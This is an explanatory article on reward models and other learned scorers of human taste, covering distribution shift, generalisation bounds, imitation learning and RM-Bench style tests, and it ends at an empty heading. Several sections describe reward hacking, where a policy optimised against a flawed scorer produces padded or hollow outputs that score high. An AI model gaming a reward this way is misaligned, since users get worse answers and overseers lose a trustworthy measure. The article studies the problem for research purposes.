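# Do learned models of human taste still work when the style of what they judge changes?

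## How a model learns human taste, and three ways the style can shift

A learned scorer is a function, usually a neural network, that takes an item and returns a number meant to match human judgement of how good the item is. The item can be a chatbot's answer, a photograph, a research proposal or a position in a board game. Developers build scorers because people cannot look at everything. Developers of image generators use them to filter training pictures, pick the best of several outputs, and steer further training (Xu, 2026, *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*). Chatbot developers use reward models, which are learned scorers trained on human choices between outputs, in similar ways.

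Taste is the pattern of human judgements, whether from one person or a crowd, that a scorer should reproduce. The scorer learns it only from examples, which always come in some particular style, such as answers of a certain length or photographs with a certain finish. The scorer is later used on other material, and a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. The output doesn't reveal this problem, because a scorer returns a number for both familiar and unfamiliar material.

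### From one choice to a score

In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models with human feedback, Lambert prints two chatbots' answers to a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem is in rhymed couplets. The other rhymes loosely and plays on the idea that goldfish have a three-second memory. There is no correct answer to check them against, so developers ask people which poem they prefer. If a reader picks the couplets, the two poems and that choice make up a preference pair, which is two items with a label marking the one the person preferred.

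Tesauro's *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, from the late 1980s, explains why it helps to ask experts for choices instead of scores when teaching a neural network to play backgammon. Scoring every legal move, including the hopeless ones, would take an expert an enormous amount of time, and experts in many fields do not think in absolute scores. But they make choices constantly, and anyone can record what they chose and what they passed over.

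Turning choices into scores takes a statistical assumption, and nearly everyone uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model each item has a hidden score r, and the chance that a person prefers A to B depends on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the probability is 50%. If A scores one point higher, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 gives about 73%. A two-point gap gives 88%, and a three-point gap gives 95%.

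Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how developers usually fit these scores for text. They take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of a text into a single number. Both goldfish poems go through this same network, which scores each one. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the reader's choice. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.31 if the couplets lead by one point, and 1.31 if they trail by one. Training then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, and repeats this over the rest of the dataset.

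Any feature that helps the network separate winners from losers will lower that loss. This includes spurious cues, which are features that correlated with human preference in the training data but weren't the reason for it. For example, if people preferred careful answers and those tended to be long, length alone would predict many of the labels.

The formula also limits what a score can mean. Only differences count, so adding five points to every item changes no prediction. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) generalizes this, showing that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A score of 4 for a poem and 2 for a legal summary therefore doesn't mean the poem is better. Single numbers also force a consistent order, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Tesauro wanted this for backgammon,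 but Lambert notes in the lecture that human preferences do not always obey it. Finally, a predicted 73% can describe one person who wavers or a crowd that splits 73 to 27, and the model cannot distinguish between them.

### Where the number comes from

The network with an extra layer is called a scalar reward model because it outputs a single number, or scalar. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) distinguish it from two other designs, implicit and generative reward models.

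An implicit reward model is a language model whose own probabilities are used to score answers. Rafailov and colleagues train the language model directly on preference pairs, with no separate scorer. An answer's score is then β log(p/p_ref), where p is the probability that the trained model assigns to the answer and p_ref is the probability that a reference model assigns to it. The reference is normally the same model before this training. The full expression has another term, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the couplets and halved that of the looser poem. With β set to 1, the score gap is the logarithm of 4, about 1.39, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives an 80% chance that a reader prefers the couplets. The same network is both the policy, meaning the model that acts or generates, and the scorer that judges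 it.

To use a generative judge, a developer gives a language model instructions, a question and two answers, and has it write a verdict. Under a well-known set of instructions reproduced in the textbook, the judge must give a short explanation before its verdict and consider qualities such as accuracy, depth and creativity. It must also ignore the length of the answers, so whoever wrote the instructions evidently expected style to affect the verdict. Other versions skip the written verdict and use the probability of a particular word as the score. A generative judge may never have trained on preference pairs for the task at hand, in which case its taste comes from its general training and the instructions.

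Aesthetic scorers do the same job for images, trained on human ratings or choices. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues explain in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) that computer-vision researchers have long treated the task as predicting a number. They study the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a small network that takes its input from CLIP, a model that converts pictures into lists of numbers. The predictor rates a picture from 1 to 10 without using the prompt that produced it, according to *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023). PickScore and HPSv2, two other common scorers, also build on a CLIP-type model but learn from people's choices between two images made for the same prompt. PickScore's choices come from users of a web app who generated the pictures themselves.

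### Finished and unfinished work

All of these score a finished item. A good deal of human judgement concerns work in progress, as when a chess player sizes up a position long before the end. A value function is an estimate of how good a position or unfinished work is, judged by the outcome expected from it. For text, *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) gives the definition

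V(prompt, text so far) = the average of r(prompt, whole text) over the ways a given language model would finish it.

If a model given half a poem would finish it well half the time, for a reward of 3, and badly the other half, for −1, the half-poem has a value of 1. The same half-poem would have a higher value if a better model were finishing it. So a value function can go out of date when the policy changes, even if human taste stays the same. In mathematics, where the final answer is either right or wrong, the corresponding value of a partial solution is the probability that the final answer will be correct given the steps so far. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) interprets scores for partial solutions this way.

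Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that an ordinary reward model is not guaranteed to give sensible scores to unfinished text, such as half a poem. Bradley-Terry training on whole texts places no constraint on the scores of fragments. A function that gives every fragment zero and every complete text its proper score fits the training pairs perfectly, but it cannot guide a writer before the last word. To fix this, they cut both texts of a pair at the same point and give each fragment the label of its whole text. People find fragments hard to compare directly, but with enough data and a flexible enough network, the difference between two fragments' scores then gives the probability that the first will become the preferred text. *Cascade Reward Sampling* presents a more favorable view of using ordinary reward models on fragments,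 provided that the fragment stops at a natural break in meaning.

Two backgammon programs show that value functions can rely on human judgement to different degrees. Tesauro's network learned to evaluate positions in unfinished games by copying an expert's choices. TD-Gammon, a later program, used temporal-difference learning, correcting each estimate by comparing it with the next one as the game went on. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* presents the program partly as a test of that method against training on expert-labelled examples. Learning to predict outcomes requires no expert taste when the rules of the game decide who wins. But if the outcome is a human verdict, such as whether a reader liked the finished poem, a value function trained on outcomes is a model of human taste.

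### Style, content and the three shifts

Style means the features of an item that can change while its content stays the same, such as length, formatting, register or visual finish. Zhou and Li divide the style of a text into five-level scales for formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structural coherence. A definition of armed robbery can score high or low on most of these scales and still describe the same crime.

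Style and content are easy to separate in legal definitions and mathematical proofs, but hard to separate in the goldfish poems, which without their rhymes and rhythm say only that a fish is cheerful. Someone who prefers Impressionist to Cubist paintings is judging style, and would be puzzled to hear that style shouldn't count. Taylor and colleagues argue that what people find aesthetic is tied to their personal taste and cultural values, so no single measure of it can serve everyone. In writing and art, then, a scorer whose ranking changes with the style may be wrong or may be reflecting people's taste correctly, and one has to ask the people whose taste it models to find out which.

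**Item shift** is distribution shift in which the items look different but the taste the scorer should match stays the same. For example, a teacher who has marked typed essays all year might receive a handwritten batch, and the better essay should still get the better mark. A scorer generalises under item shift if it still ranks the better item higher. A scorer that relied on a spurious cue will fail if the new style removes the cue or attaches it to the worse item.

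**Preference shift** is distribution shift in which what people want has changed because of a new audience, request or period. In Zhou and Li's armed-robbery example, the terse, highly formal text is best for a user who needs a precise legal definition, while the casual, wordy one is best for a user preparing a safety workshop for teenagers. The correct ranking flips even though the texts are unchanged, so a scorer that keeps its ranking fails. A scorer can only succeed if it receives information about the change. This rules out designs such as the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which takes no prompt and so must rank two given pictures the same way whatever the user asked for.

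If a developer made a scorer completely insensitive to register, it would handle changes of register well under item shift but do very badly on the workshop request. Its scores should depend on style only when the request makes style relevant, which is much harder to specify.

**Optimisation-induced shift** comes from training or selecting outputs for high scores. A policy trained this way is like pupils who learn that a marker likes long essays with plenty of quotations, and then write essays longer and fuller of quotations than any in previous years, some of them with no argument. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how this happens in language models. The comparison data come from one distribution of responses and the optimised policy produces another, so styles, lengths, formats or loopholes that were rare in the data can become common. Picking the highest-scoring of many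 candidates has a similar but milder effect, without any training. To generalise under this shift, a model of taste must still give higher scores to what people like, even among items that exist because they score high. The usual training objective includes a partial safeguard. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, it subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, in part to keep the outputs in the region where the reward model is accurate.

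Real cases often combine these shifts. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, point out that two datasets of human preferences may differ in their prompts, response styles, annotation procedures and preference policies, even when both cover the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. If a scorer trained on one dataset does badly on the other, the cause could be unfamiliar items, changed taste or both, and accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish between them.

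### How researchers measure it

In an in-distribution test, researchers train the scorer on some of a dataset's preference pairs and test it on the rest. The scorer hasn't seen the test pairs, but they come from the same sources and the same kind of annotators, so any spurious cue in the training data is probably there too and still helps predict which item people preferred. An out-of-distribution test uses pairs from a different source. Le and colleagues use a strict "zero-shot" form, in which training uses no examples from the new dataset.

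The usual measure in both tests is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the scorer gives the preferred item the higher score. Guessing gives 50%, and the ceiling is often well below 100% because people disagree. If the true gap in every pair were one point on the Bradley-Terry scale, a perfect scorer would match only about 73% of individual labels.

Best-of-N accuracy is stricter than pairwise accuracy. The scorer rates N candidates, one of which is the preferred item, and succeeds only if it rates that item highest. Zhou and Li use four candidates, so guessing gives 25%. Pairwise accuracy can't be converted into best-of-four accuracy, because the result depends on how the errors are distributed across the sets. For example, 100 sets of four contain 300 comparisons between the preferred item and a rival, and a scorer that gets 80% of them right makes 60 errors. It picks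 the preferred item in only 40 sets if each error falls in a different set, but in 80 if the errors fall three to a set.

Neither measure can detect optimisation-induced shift on a fixed collection of answers, because the answers that exploit a scorer may not exist until somebody optimises against it. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well a scorer predicts preferences on the kind of data it was trained on and how well it does so on the optimised policy's outputs. Measuring that gap requires new human judgements of those outputs, which is the work the scorer was built to reduce.

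## What theory says about scores outside the training data

A small invented model shows how a scorer can do well on an in-distribution test and badly elsewhere. Suppose a scorer compares pairs of answers in two ways. In a share L of pairs it gives the higher score to the longer answer, whatever the content. In the rest it judges the content, and agrees with people with accuracy a. People prefer the longer answer in a share q of pairs, and q is the same in both groups. The scorer's pairwise accuracy is then

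accuracy = (1 − L)a + Lq

Let L be 0.5 and a be 1, so the scorer picks the longer answer half the time and judges content perfectly otherwise. If the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80%. In a collection full of padded answers, where the longer one is better in only 20% of pairs, accuracy drops to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%, although neither the scorer nor people's taste has changed.

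A held-out test from the original source cannot detect this, because q is 0.6 there too. The length-following scorer gets 80% on that test, but so would a scorer that ignored length and judged content with 80% accuracy, and that scorer would keep its 80% on the padded collection. More test pairs from the same source would make both figures more precise but would not separate them. A tester who already suspected length could separately check the pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, where the length-following scorer gets only half right. But the tester would have to know which cue to look for, and if the longer answer always won in the source, there would be no such pairs.

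Training can also favour length over content. If length predicts the preferred answer in 90% of the training pairs (q = 0.9) and the best available judgement of content is right in 80%, a scorer that uses only length will be more accurate on those pairs than one that judges content. On the padded collection, the length-based scorer is right only 20% of the time, much worse than guessing.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not fix this. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) shows this for behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the action a human took. In one example, a driver brakes according to the car's motion and how slippery the road was a moment ago. The recordings contain the motion but only noisy signs of slipperiness, such as wheel slip. A cloned policy learns how those signs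 correlated with braking. In a car with differently calibrated sensors, the same signs correspond to different levels of slipperiness, so the policy brakes wrongly even though the driver's rule still holds. This bias remains however many recordings the policy trained on.

Leaving out the noisy signs doesn't reliably help either. The policy then has to rely on how motion correlated with slipperiness in the recordings, and that correlation can change too. Similarly, a scorer that cannot use length might rely on another feature that usually accompanies length.

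### How fast the error can grow

How bad can it get? One answer depends on how much more common each item becomes. Write p_train(x) for how common a pair x is in the training source, p_use(x) for how common it is in use, and err(x) for the chance that the scorer ranks it wrongly. The density ratio of x is p_use(x)/p_train(x). If this ratio is never above C, then p_use(x) is at most C × p_train(x) for every pair, and summing over pairs gives

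error in use = Σ p_use(x) err(x) ≤ C × Σ p_train(x) err(x) = C × error on the training source.

A scorer with 5% error and a C of 10 could be wrong up to 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Once C reaches 20, the bound is useless because it allows 100% error.

The two-cue scorer reaches this limit exactly, without an adversary, because one of its cues stops working. With a at 1, all its mistakes are in pairs where the shorter answer is better. Those pairs make up 40% of the original source and 80% of the padded collection, so C is 2, and the error doubles from 20% to 40%.

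If some items never occur in the training source, their density ratio is infinite and there is no bound. Two scorers could agree on every pair of essays but rank every pair of haiku in opposite orders, and training on essays would not favour either scorer. In practice, a network's haiku scores depend on its architecture and earlier training. They may be quite good, but this argument can't guarantee it.

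Long texts make the largest ratio a harsh measure. If each word of a 100-word answer is only 1.1 times as likely under the new source, given the words before it, the whole answer is about 13,800 times as likely. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, therefore also use an average ratio, taken over the items that occur in use. They point out that it can stay small in cases where the largest ratio is exponentially large. With an average ratio of K,

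average error in use ≤ √(K × mean squared error on the training source).

The square root makes this bound looser when the error is small. For a scorer with 5% error and an average ratio of 4, the bound allows an error of about 45%.

If developers knew the density ratios, they could correct the training by multiplying each training pair's loss by its ratio. Pairs that are rare in training and common in use would then count for more, and the weighted average loss would match the average loss in use. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) explains that the true ratios are usually unknown, and that the correction can be fragile when developers estimate them, with high variance even for shifts that look minor. No weighting helps with items that the training data lack altogether.

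Variety in the prompts matters separately from the number of answers. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies scorers fitted to numerical ratings of several answers to each prompt. One part of its error bound shrinks as the total number of answers grows, but another part shrinks only as the number of prompts grows. With 10,000 rated answers in total, spreading them over 5,000 prompts instead of 1,000 makes the second part five times smaller.

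They also compare fitting the ratings directly with fitting the differences between answers to the same prompt. Like Bradley-Terry training, taking differences removes anything that depends only on the prompt. It does not remove the effect of length, because one answer is usually longer than the other. Taking differences can also increase the variance of the estimates, so neither method is always better.

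### A small error can still lead to a bad policy

Optimisation-induced shift adds a difficulty, because the scorer's own mistakes affect which items turn up.

Suppose 999 of every 1,000 answers a chatbot writes are ordinary. Readers value them at between 0.1 and 0.9, and the scorer rates them all correctly. The remaining answer is a string of impressive quotations with no argument, which readers value at 0 and the scorer rates at 1. The scorer misranks a random pair of answers only when exactly one is a string of quotations. This happens about 0.2% of the time, so its pairwise accuracy is 99.8%. But a policy that maximises the score writes only strings of quotations, which readers value at 0.

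More training pairs would probably correct this mistake. But the same arithmetic applies to an answer that occurs once in a million, so a low average error alone never rules out this kind of failure. The failure requires that bad answers are rare in the training data, that the scorer overrates them, and that the policy can produce them freely. If the policy can't make any answer more than ten times as common as the chatbot did, the quotations stay below 1% of its output, and the density-ratio bound applies again with C = 10.

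Huang and colleagues prove that a cleverer way of using the scorer cannot remove the problem entirely. They compare the policy a developer ends up with to a good policy that the developer would like to match. The shortfall in true reward is called regret. Let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error on the original model's answers, and K the average density ratio between the good policy and that model. For every method of choosing answers, and any achievable K of at least 16, there is some case in which

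regret ≥ ¼ × √(K × ε²).

With a typical error ε of 0.01 and a K of 10,000, that is 0.25, or 25 times the typical error. This happens because the original model rarely writes the kind of answer the good policy writes. A scorer can misjudge those answers badly with little effect on its average error, and then no method can reliably find them. Upper bounds on regret, including those of Lee and colleagues, depend on the training data covering the good answers well enough.

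When we pick the best of N candidates, the damage depends on N, which sets the amount of optimisation. In the quotation example, the chance that the set contains a string of quotations is about 1% for 10 candidates, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. Huang and colleagues derive a regret bound for this method with two parts. One falls as N grows, because a larger set is more likely to include an excellent answer, and the other grows as √(N × ε²). So there is a best N, but the scores are not enough to find it. Huang and colleagues also give a selection method that discounts answers requiring a large density ratio. Its regret matches the lower bound up to a constant and does not get worse as N increases.

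A scorer can rank every pair of answers correctly and still favor a policy that gives worse answers on average. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a score unhackable if raising its average can never lower the average true reward. Suppose three answers have true values of 3, 2 and 0, and a scorer gives them 3, 1 and 0, which preserves their order. A policy that always gives the middle answer has a true value of 2 and a score of 1. A policy that gives the best or the worst answer with equal probability averages 1.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the score but lowers the true value. Training all the way to the maximum score would avoid this by ending at the best answer, but real training stops early and has to trade off performance across many prompts.

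Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy can randomize among its options in any proportions, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe the remaining exception, a score that is the true reward on a different scale.

Since that standard is nearly impossible to meet, Laidlaw and colleagues require only that the score correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. For example, average vehicle speed is a reasonable stand-in for short commutes because the two go together under ordinary human driving. Reward hacking then means optimising the score and ending up with less true reward than the base policy had. Under this definition, the score can be very wrong in situations the base policy rarely reaches, which matches how people choose such measures.

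Theory also supports the usual penalty on drifting from the starting policy. Subtracting such a penalty from the learned score gives a guaranteed lower limit on the change in true reward. The penalty must be larger when the learned score correlates less strongly with true reward. The recommended penalty compares the situations and actions that the trained and starting policies reach, and it grows with the average density ratio between them. It does not make the scorer any better at judging unfamiliar styles.

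### Mistakes that compound

A policy can also move outside the training data when it isn't optimising a score. For example, a model trained to continue an author's drafts one sentence at a time might write a clumsy sentence, which makes the draft slightly unlike anything the author wrote. Its next sentence has to continue that draft, so it is more likely to go wrong.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost in behavioural cloning. Suppose the task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and on situations the expert would reach the imitator makes a mistake with probability e. In the worst case, the first mistake puts the imitator in unfamiliar territory for good, and every remaining step costs 1. A mistake at step 1 then costs T, a mistake at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on. Adding these up gives

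e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = eT(T + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of T. The usual statement of the theorem is that the extra cost is at most eT². If each mistake affected only its own step, the total would be eT. With an e of 0.001 and 100 steps, the theorem allows an extra cost of 10, against 0.1 without compounding.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a formula from one such case, a sequence-prediction example in which the expected number of mistakes grows this way. The formula follows if a mistake makes every later prediction wrong until another mistake cancels it. For the same e and T, it gives about 4.7 mistakes, nearly 50 times the uncompounded figure.

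They also give a condition under which the growth is linear. If a single wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most uTe. For a mistake that takes five steps to repair, this bound is 0.5 in the running example. But here e must be the error rate in the situations the imitator reaches, which ordinary recordings of the expert don't measure. Someone has to ask the expert what to do in those situations, which is the idea behind their method, DAgger.

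For over a decade, researchers widely took the quadratic growth to be a basic weakness of learning from recordings. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that much of it depends on how one trains and counts. They use the same logarithmic loss as reward-model training, applied to the probability of the expert's action. It is also the standard loss for language models. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and one of the policies that the model can represent is the expert's. Then with high probability

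regret ≤ 8R × log(2M/δ)/n,

where R is the range of the total reward for a whole episode, M is the number of policies the model can represent, n is the number of complete demonstrations, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The number of steps does not appear.

The proof uses whole episodes instead of single steps. Until the imitator first departs from the expert's choices, it is on a path the expert would also have taken. The chance of a departure somewhere in the episode is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, so moving from the expert's situations to the imitator's adds no extra penalty. A departure loses at most R. With the logarithmic loss, the chance of any departure falls in proportion to 1/n, because a longer demonstration also contains more choices to learn from.

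The older theorem is still correct. It bounds regret for a given error per step, whereas Foster and colleagues bound it for a given number of demonstrations. Suppose log M divided by n is 0.001, and an episode has 100 steps worth up to one point each. Ignoring constants, the older analysis of behavioural cloning gives a regret of 10, and the new one gives 0.1.

The dependence on the number of steps returns if the conditions fail:

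| Condition that changes | What happens to the guarantee |
|---|---|
| The policy uses separate parameters for every step | M grows so fast with the number of steps that the quadratic growth returns when each step carries reward |
| The expert sometimes acts differently in the same situation | When each step carries reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the number of steps |
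| No available policy matches the expert | The remaining mismatch per step can still multiply with the number of steps |

The top row is less of a concern for language models because they share their parameters across steps. The other two rows are more serious for human taste. A writer given the same half-finished draft twice will probably continue it in two different ways, and nobody knows whether a given network can represent the writer's choices. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, the experts were neural networks and the imitators had the same architecture, which guaranteed that a matching policy existed. Regret didn't grow noticeably with the number of steps in a simulated walking task or an Atari game. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences needed a more complicated expert.

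### Imitators that can stop

The analysis by Foster and colleagues covers only the shift that an imitator causes by its own actions, while the rules of the environment stay the same. If those rules change too, the imitator may face situations that the demonstrations contain no information about, and no amount of data from the old environment will supply it.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies an imitator that is allowed to stop. It has full expert demonstrations from the training environment, but from the new environment it has only recordings of the situations the expert passed through, without the expert's actions. The goal is a policy that rarely stops in the training environment and, in the new one, does nearly as well as the expert until it stops.

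Their algorithm first collects all the policies that agree with every demonstration. It picks one to act and a few others as validators. The acting policy stops as soon as any validator would take a different action. The expert's own policy is in the collection but may not be among the validators, so the acting policy could depart from it before any validator disagrees.

A few validators make that unlikely. If nine validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same pool, then by symmetry the chance that the challenger alone disagrees first is at most one in ten. A game-theoretic argument extends this from a random challenger to every policy in the pool, including the expert's. The result does not depend on the number of steps or the size of the pool.

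Suppose there are n recordings of each kind and regret is measured as a share of the largest possible cost. For experts who always act the same way, the stopping rate in the training environment and the regret in the new one both fall roughly as √(log M/n), so halving both takes about four times as many recordings. Goel and colleagues prove that when experts vary, halving both can take at least eight times as many demonstrations, even in a one-step task.

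The guarantee holds for any change in the environment, but only because the imitator is allowed to stop. Unless the change is limited, there is no limit on how often it stops in the new environment, and a policy that always stops immediately makes no mistakes but is useless. In a test on a simulated lunar lander trained without wind, a simplified version of the method, at a suitable setting, almost never handed over control in still air but often did so in wind.

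Goel and colleagues also consider the case where the two environments have different experts, which is close to preference shift. The guarantee then depends on whether a single policy can agree with both experts. If the best such policy departs from one of them in 4% of episodes, this adds about √0.04, or 20 percentage points, to the bound, ignoring constants. The bound becomes useless when the experts have incompatible preferences.

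The same idea would suit scorers. If the longer answer won every training pair, a scorer that follows length and a scorer that judges content would both fit the data perfectly. They would disagree when a new source pairs a short, good answer with a longer, worse one, and a system that compared them could pass that pair to a person. Choosing between two answers is a single decision, the kind handled by the earlier method that Goel and colleagues build on, in which a classifier can abstain. The approach needs unlabelled examples of the new style, which are often easy to get. It also needs the right scorer to be among the candidates, because if all of them rely on the same cue, they will agree even when they are wrong.

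### How far the worst cases apply

Most of these results describe the worst case their assumptions allow. The density-ratio bound allows 5% error to become 50% when C is 10, but only if all the mistakes fall on items that become ten times as common. If the mistakes were unrelated to style, the error would stay at 5% after a change of style, however large C was. Spurious cues are dangerous because they concentrate the mistakes in pairs where the cue favors the item people like less, and a new style can make those pairs common. Huang and colleagues note that their bounds may be conservative, because mean squared error may not be the best measure of a scorer's quality.

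The theory also does not supply its own inputs, such as how often real scorers follow length or how much more common a style becomes when a chatbot gets a new audience. The share L has to be measured by experiment, for instance by making an answer longer without changing its content and seeing whether the score changes.

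## Tests that rewrite the style and keep the content

One way to measure how much style affects a scorer is to have it score a right answer and a wrong one, then score them again after rewriting them. The rewrite changes the wording, length or formatting without changing which answer is correct. If the scorer's ranking flips, that is an error and not a change in people's taste, because the correct ranking is the same in both rounds.

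*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three short accounts of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. The first correctly presents it as an illustration of quantum superposition. The second wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The third keeps the mistake and adds a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. One reward model scored them 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66, so the error lowered the score by 0.01 and the added phrase raised it by 0.19.

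Such a test labels answers by correctness, which is not quite the same as taste. A reader who knows no physics might prefer the third account. The tests assume that people want the correct answer when they can recognise it, which seems safe for physics and code but has no clear meaning for poems. Liu and colleagues dropped 286 chat prompts that didn't depend on factual knowledge, such as "How are you feeling today?"

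Researchers can give the two answers different styles or change both in the same way, and a scorer can pass one kind of test and fail the other. Giving them different styles tests whether style outweighs content in the score, as in the third account of the cat. Changing both in the same way cancels out any general bias toward long or tidy answers, and tests whether the scorer still scores the better content higher when the style is unfamiliar.

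### RM-Bench

Liu and colleagues collected about 1,300 questions in chat, code, mathematics and safety. One language model, GPT-4o, wrote both the right and the wrong answer to most of them, so a scorer couldn't pick the right answer by recognising the stronger model. Annotators checked the facts in the chat answers, while the code was checked with unit tests and the mathematics against answer keys.

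These original answers were detailed and used Markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold type and bullet points. GPT-4o removed the Markdown from each to make a detailed plain-text version, then summarised that text to make a concise one. Each question therefore has three versions of the right answer and three of the wrong one, and pairing each right version with each wrong version gives nine comparisons.

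The comparisons fall into three splits. In the Easy split, the right answer has the more elaborate style, as when a detailed right answer is paired with a concise wrong one. In the Normal split, both answers have the same style. In the Hard split, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A model that scored only content would be about equally accurate on all three.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models, and the one with the best average scored 46.6% on the Hard split, slightly worse than guessing. Those scores are out of date, but the pattern has persisted. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model in the ordinary way as a baseline for a method of reducing bias. They started from the 9-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2 and used a public preference dataset. Before any correction, the model averaged 42.4% on the Hard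 split over five training runs.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Midpoint of Easy and Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 67.8 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (2024) | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 68.6 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 63.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, unmodified (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 65.0 |

The Gemma result is recent, but the model was trained with an ordinary method, and better methods exist. Wang and colleagues report that the most resistant to the effects of length and formatting was a series of reward models whose developers selected 26 million training pairs from a pool of 40 million.

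Of the 20 best models in 2024, only SOLAR did better on the Hard split, where the wrong answer is the more elaborate one, than on the Easy split, so it evidently leaned towards plainer answers. This is still a dependence on style, and it hurts when the right answer is the more elaborate one.

The averages also hide large differences between subjects. On the Hard split, the Skywork model got only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Yet the detailed answers were only 1.6 times as long as the concise ones in mathematics and 1.25 times as long in code, compared with about nine times in chat. So the size of the style change cannot fully explain the low scores. A wrong step in a proof or a bug in a program is hard to spot, and when the scorer detects little difference in content, even a modest difference in style can decide the ranking.

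Nemotron-340B-Reward rates correctness and verbosity separately, but this didn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues found that its correctness ratings clearly separated right from wrong answers only in the safety questions, where one answer refused a request and the other complied. In mathematics and code, the ratings for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

### What the three splits reveal about the scorer

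The two-cue formula from the previous section, accuracy = (1 − L)a + Lq, can also give estimates for these splits if elaborate style replaces length as the cue. Here q is 1 on the Easy split, where the more elaborate answer is always right, and 0 on the Hard split, where it is always wrong. Subtracting the Hard score from the Easy score gives L = 87.6 − 42.4, so the Gemma model follows style in about 45% of pairs. The Hard score equals (1 − L)a, so a, the model's accuracy on content in the other pairs, is 42.4/54.8, or about 77%.

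The Normal split, where neither answer has the more elaborate style, provides a check on the formula. A rule based on style would do no better than chance there, so q is effectively 0.5. The formula predicts 65%, the midpoint of the Easy and Hard scores, but the observed score is 70.6%. This 5.6-point gap is much larger than the variation between training runs, and it isn't unique to Gemma. All 20 models that Liu and colleagues list scored about 3 to 7 points above their own midpoints.

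The misfit means that the scorer is better described as adding a bonus for elaborate style to the content's score than as switching between two rules. A scalar reward model couldn't switch rules depending on the pair, because it scores each answer separately. The bonus cancels when the styles match, and otherwise changes the ranking only if it is larger than the gap in content scores.

On this reading, L is the share of pairs in which style is strong enough to decide the ranking, assuming that content gaps are about the same in every style. The scorer still responds to content in those pairs, because to reach 70.6% on the Normal split it must rank about 62% of them correctly once the styles match. The two-cue formula assumed 50%. In the other 55% of pairs, the content gap is too large for style to overturn, and the scorer ranks 77% of these correctly. It gets the remaining 23% of this group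 wrong because it misjudges content, which no correction for style would fix.

### Where the length cue comes from

Wang and colleagues cite 2024 measurements by Singhal and colleagues, in which the longer answer was chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. Reward models trained on such data turned this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score.

Simple arithmetic shows one way this can happen. Suppose people choose the longer answer 60% of the time. If length were the only thing a scorer could use, Bradley-Terry training would give the longer answer a bonus of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41 points. That is small, but a ranking depends only on which total is higher. If two answers score the same on content, the longer one wins every time, although people chose it only 60% of the time. The shorter answer wins only if its content scores more than 0.41 points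 higher.

On the original data this is a sensible way to rank, since the longer answer is more likely to be the better one when nothing else separates the two. On the Hard split, choosing the longer answer is always wrong. Ranking this way would cause the most errors where the scorer judges content poorly, which fits the low scores in mathematics and code.

Some of the imbalance may reflect real taste, because longer answers often contain more useful information. The training labels do not distinguish readers who wanted the extra information from readers who were impressed by the length.

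### Changing both answers in the same way

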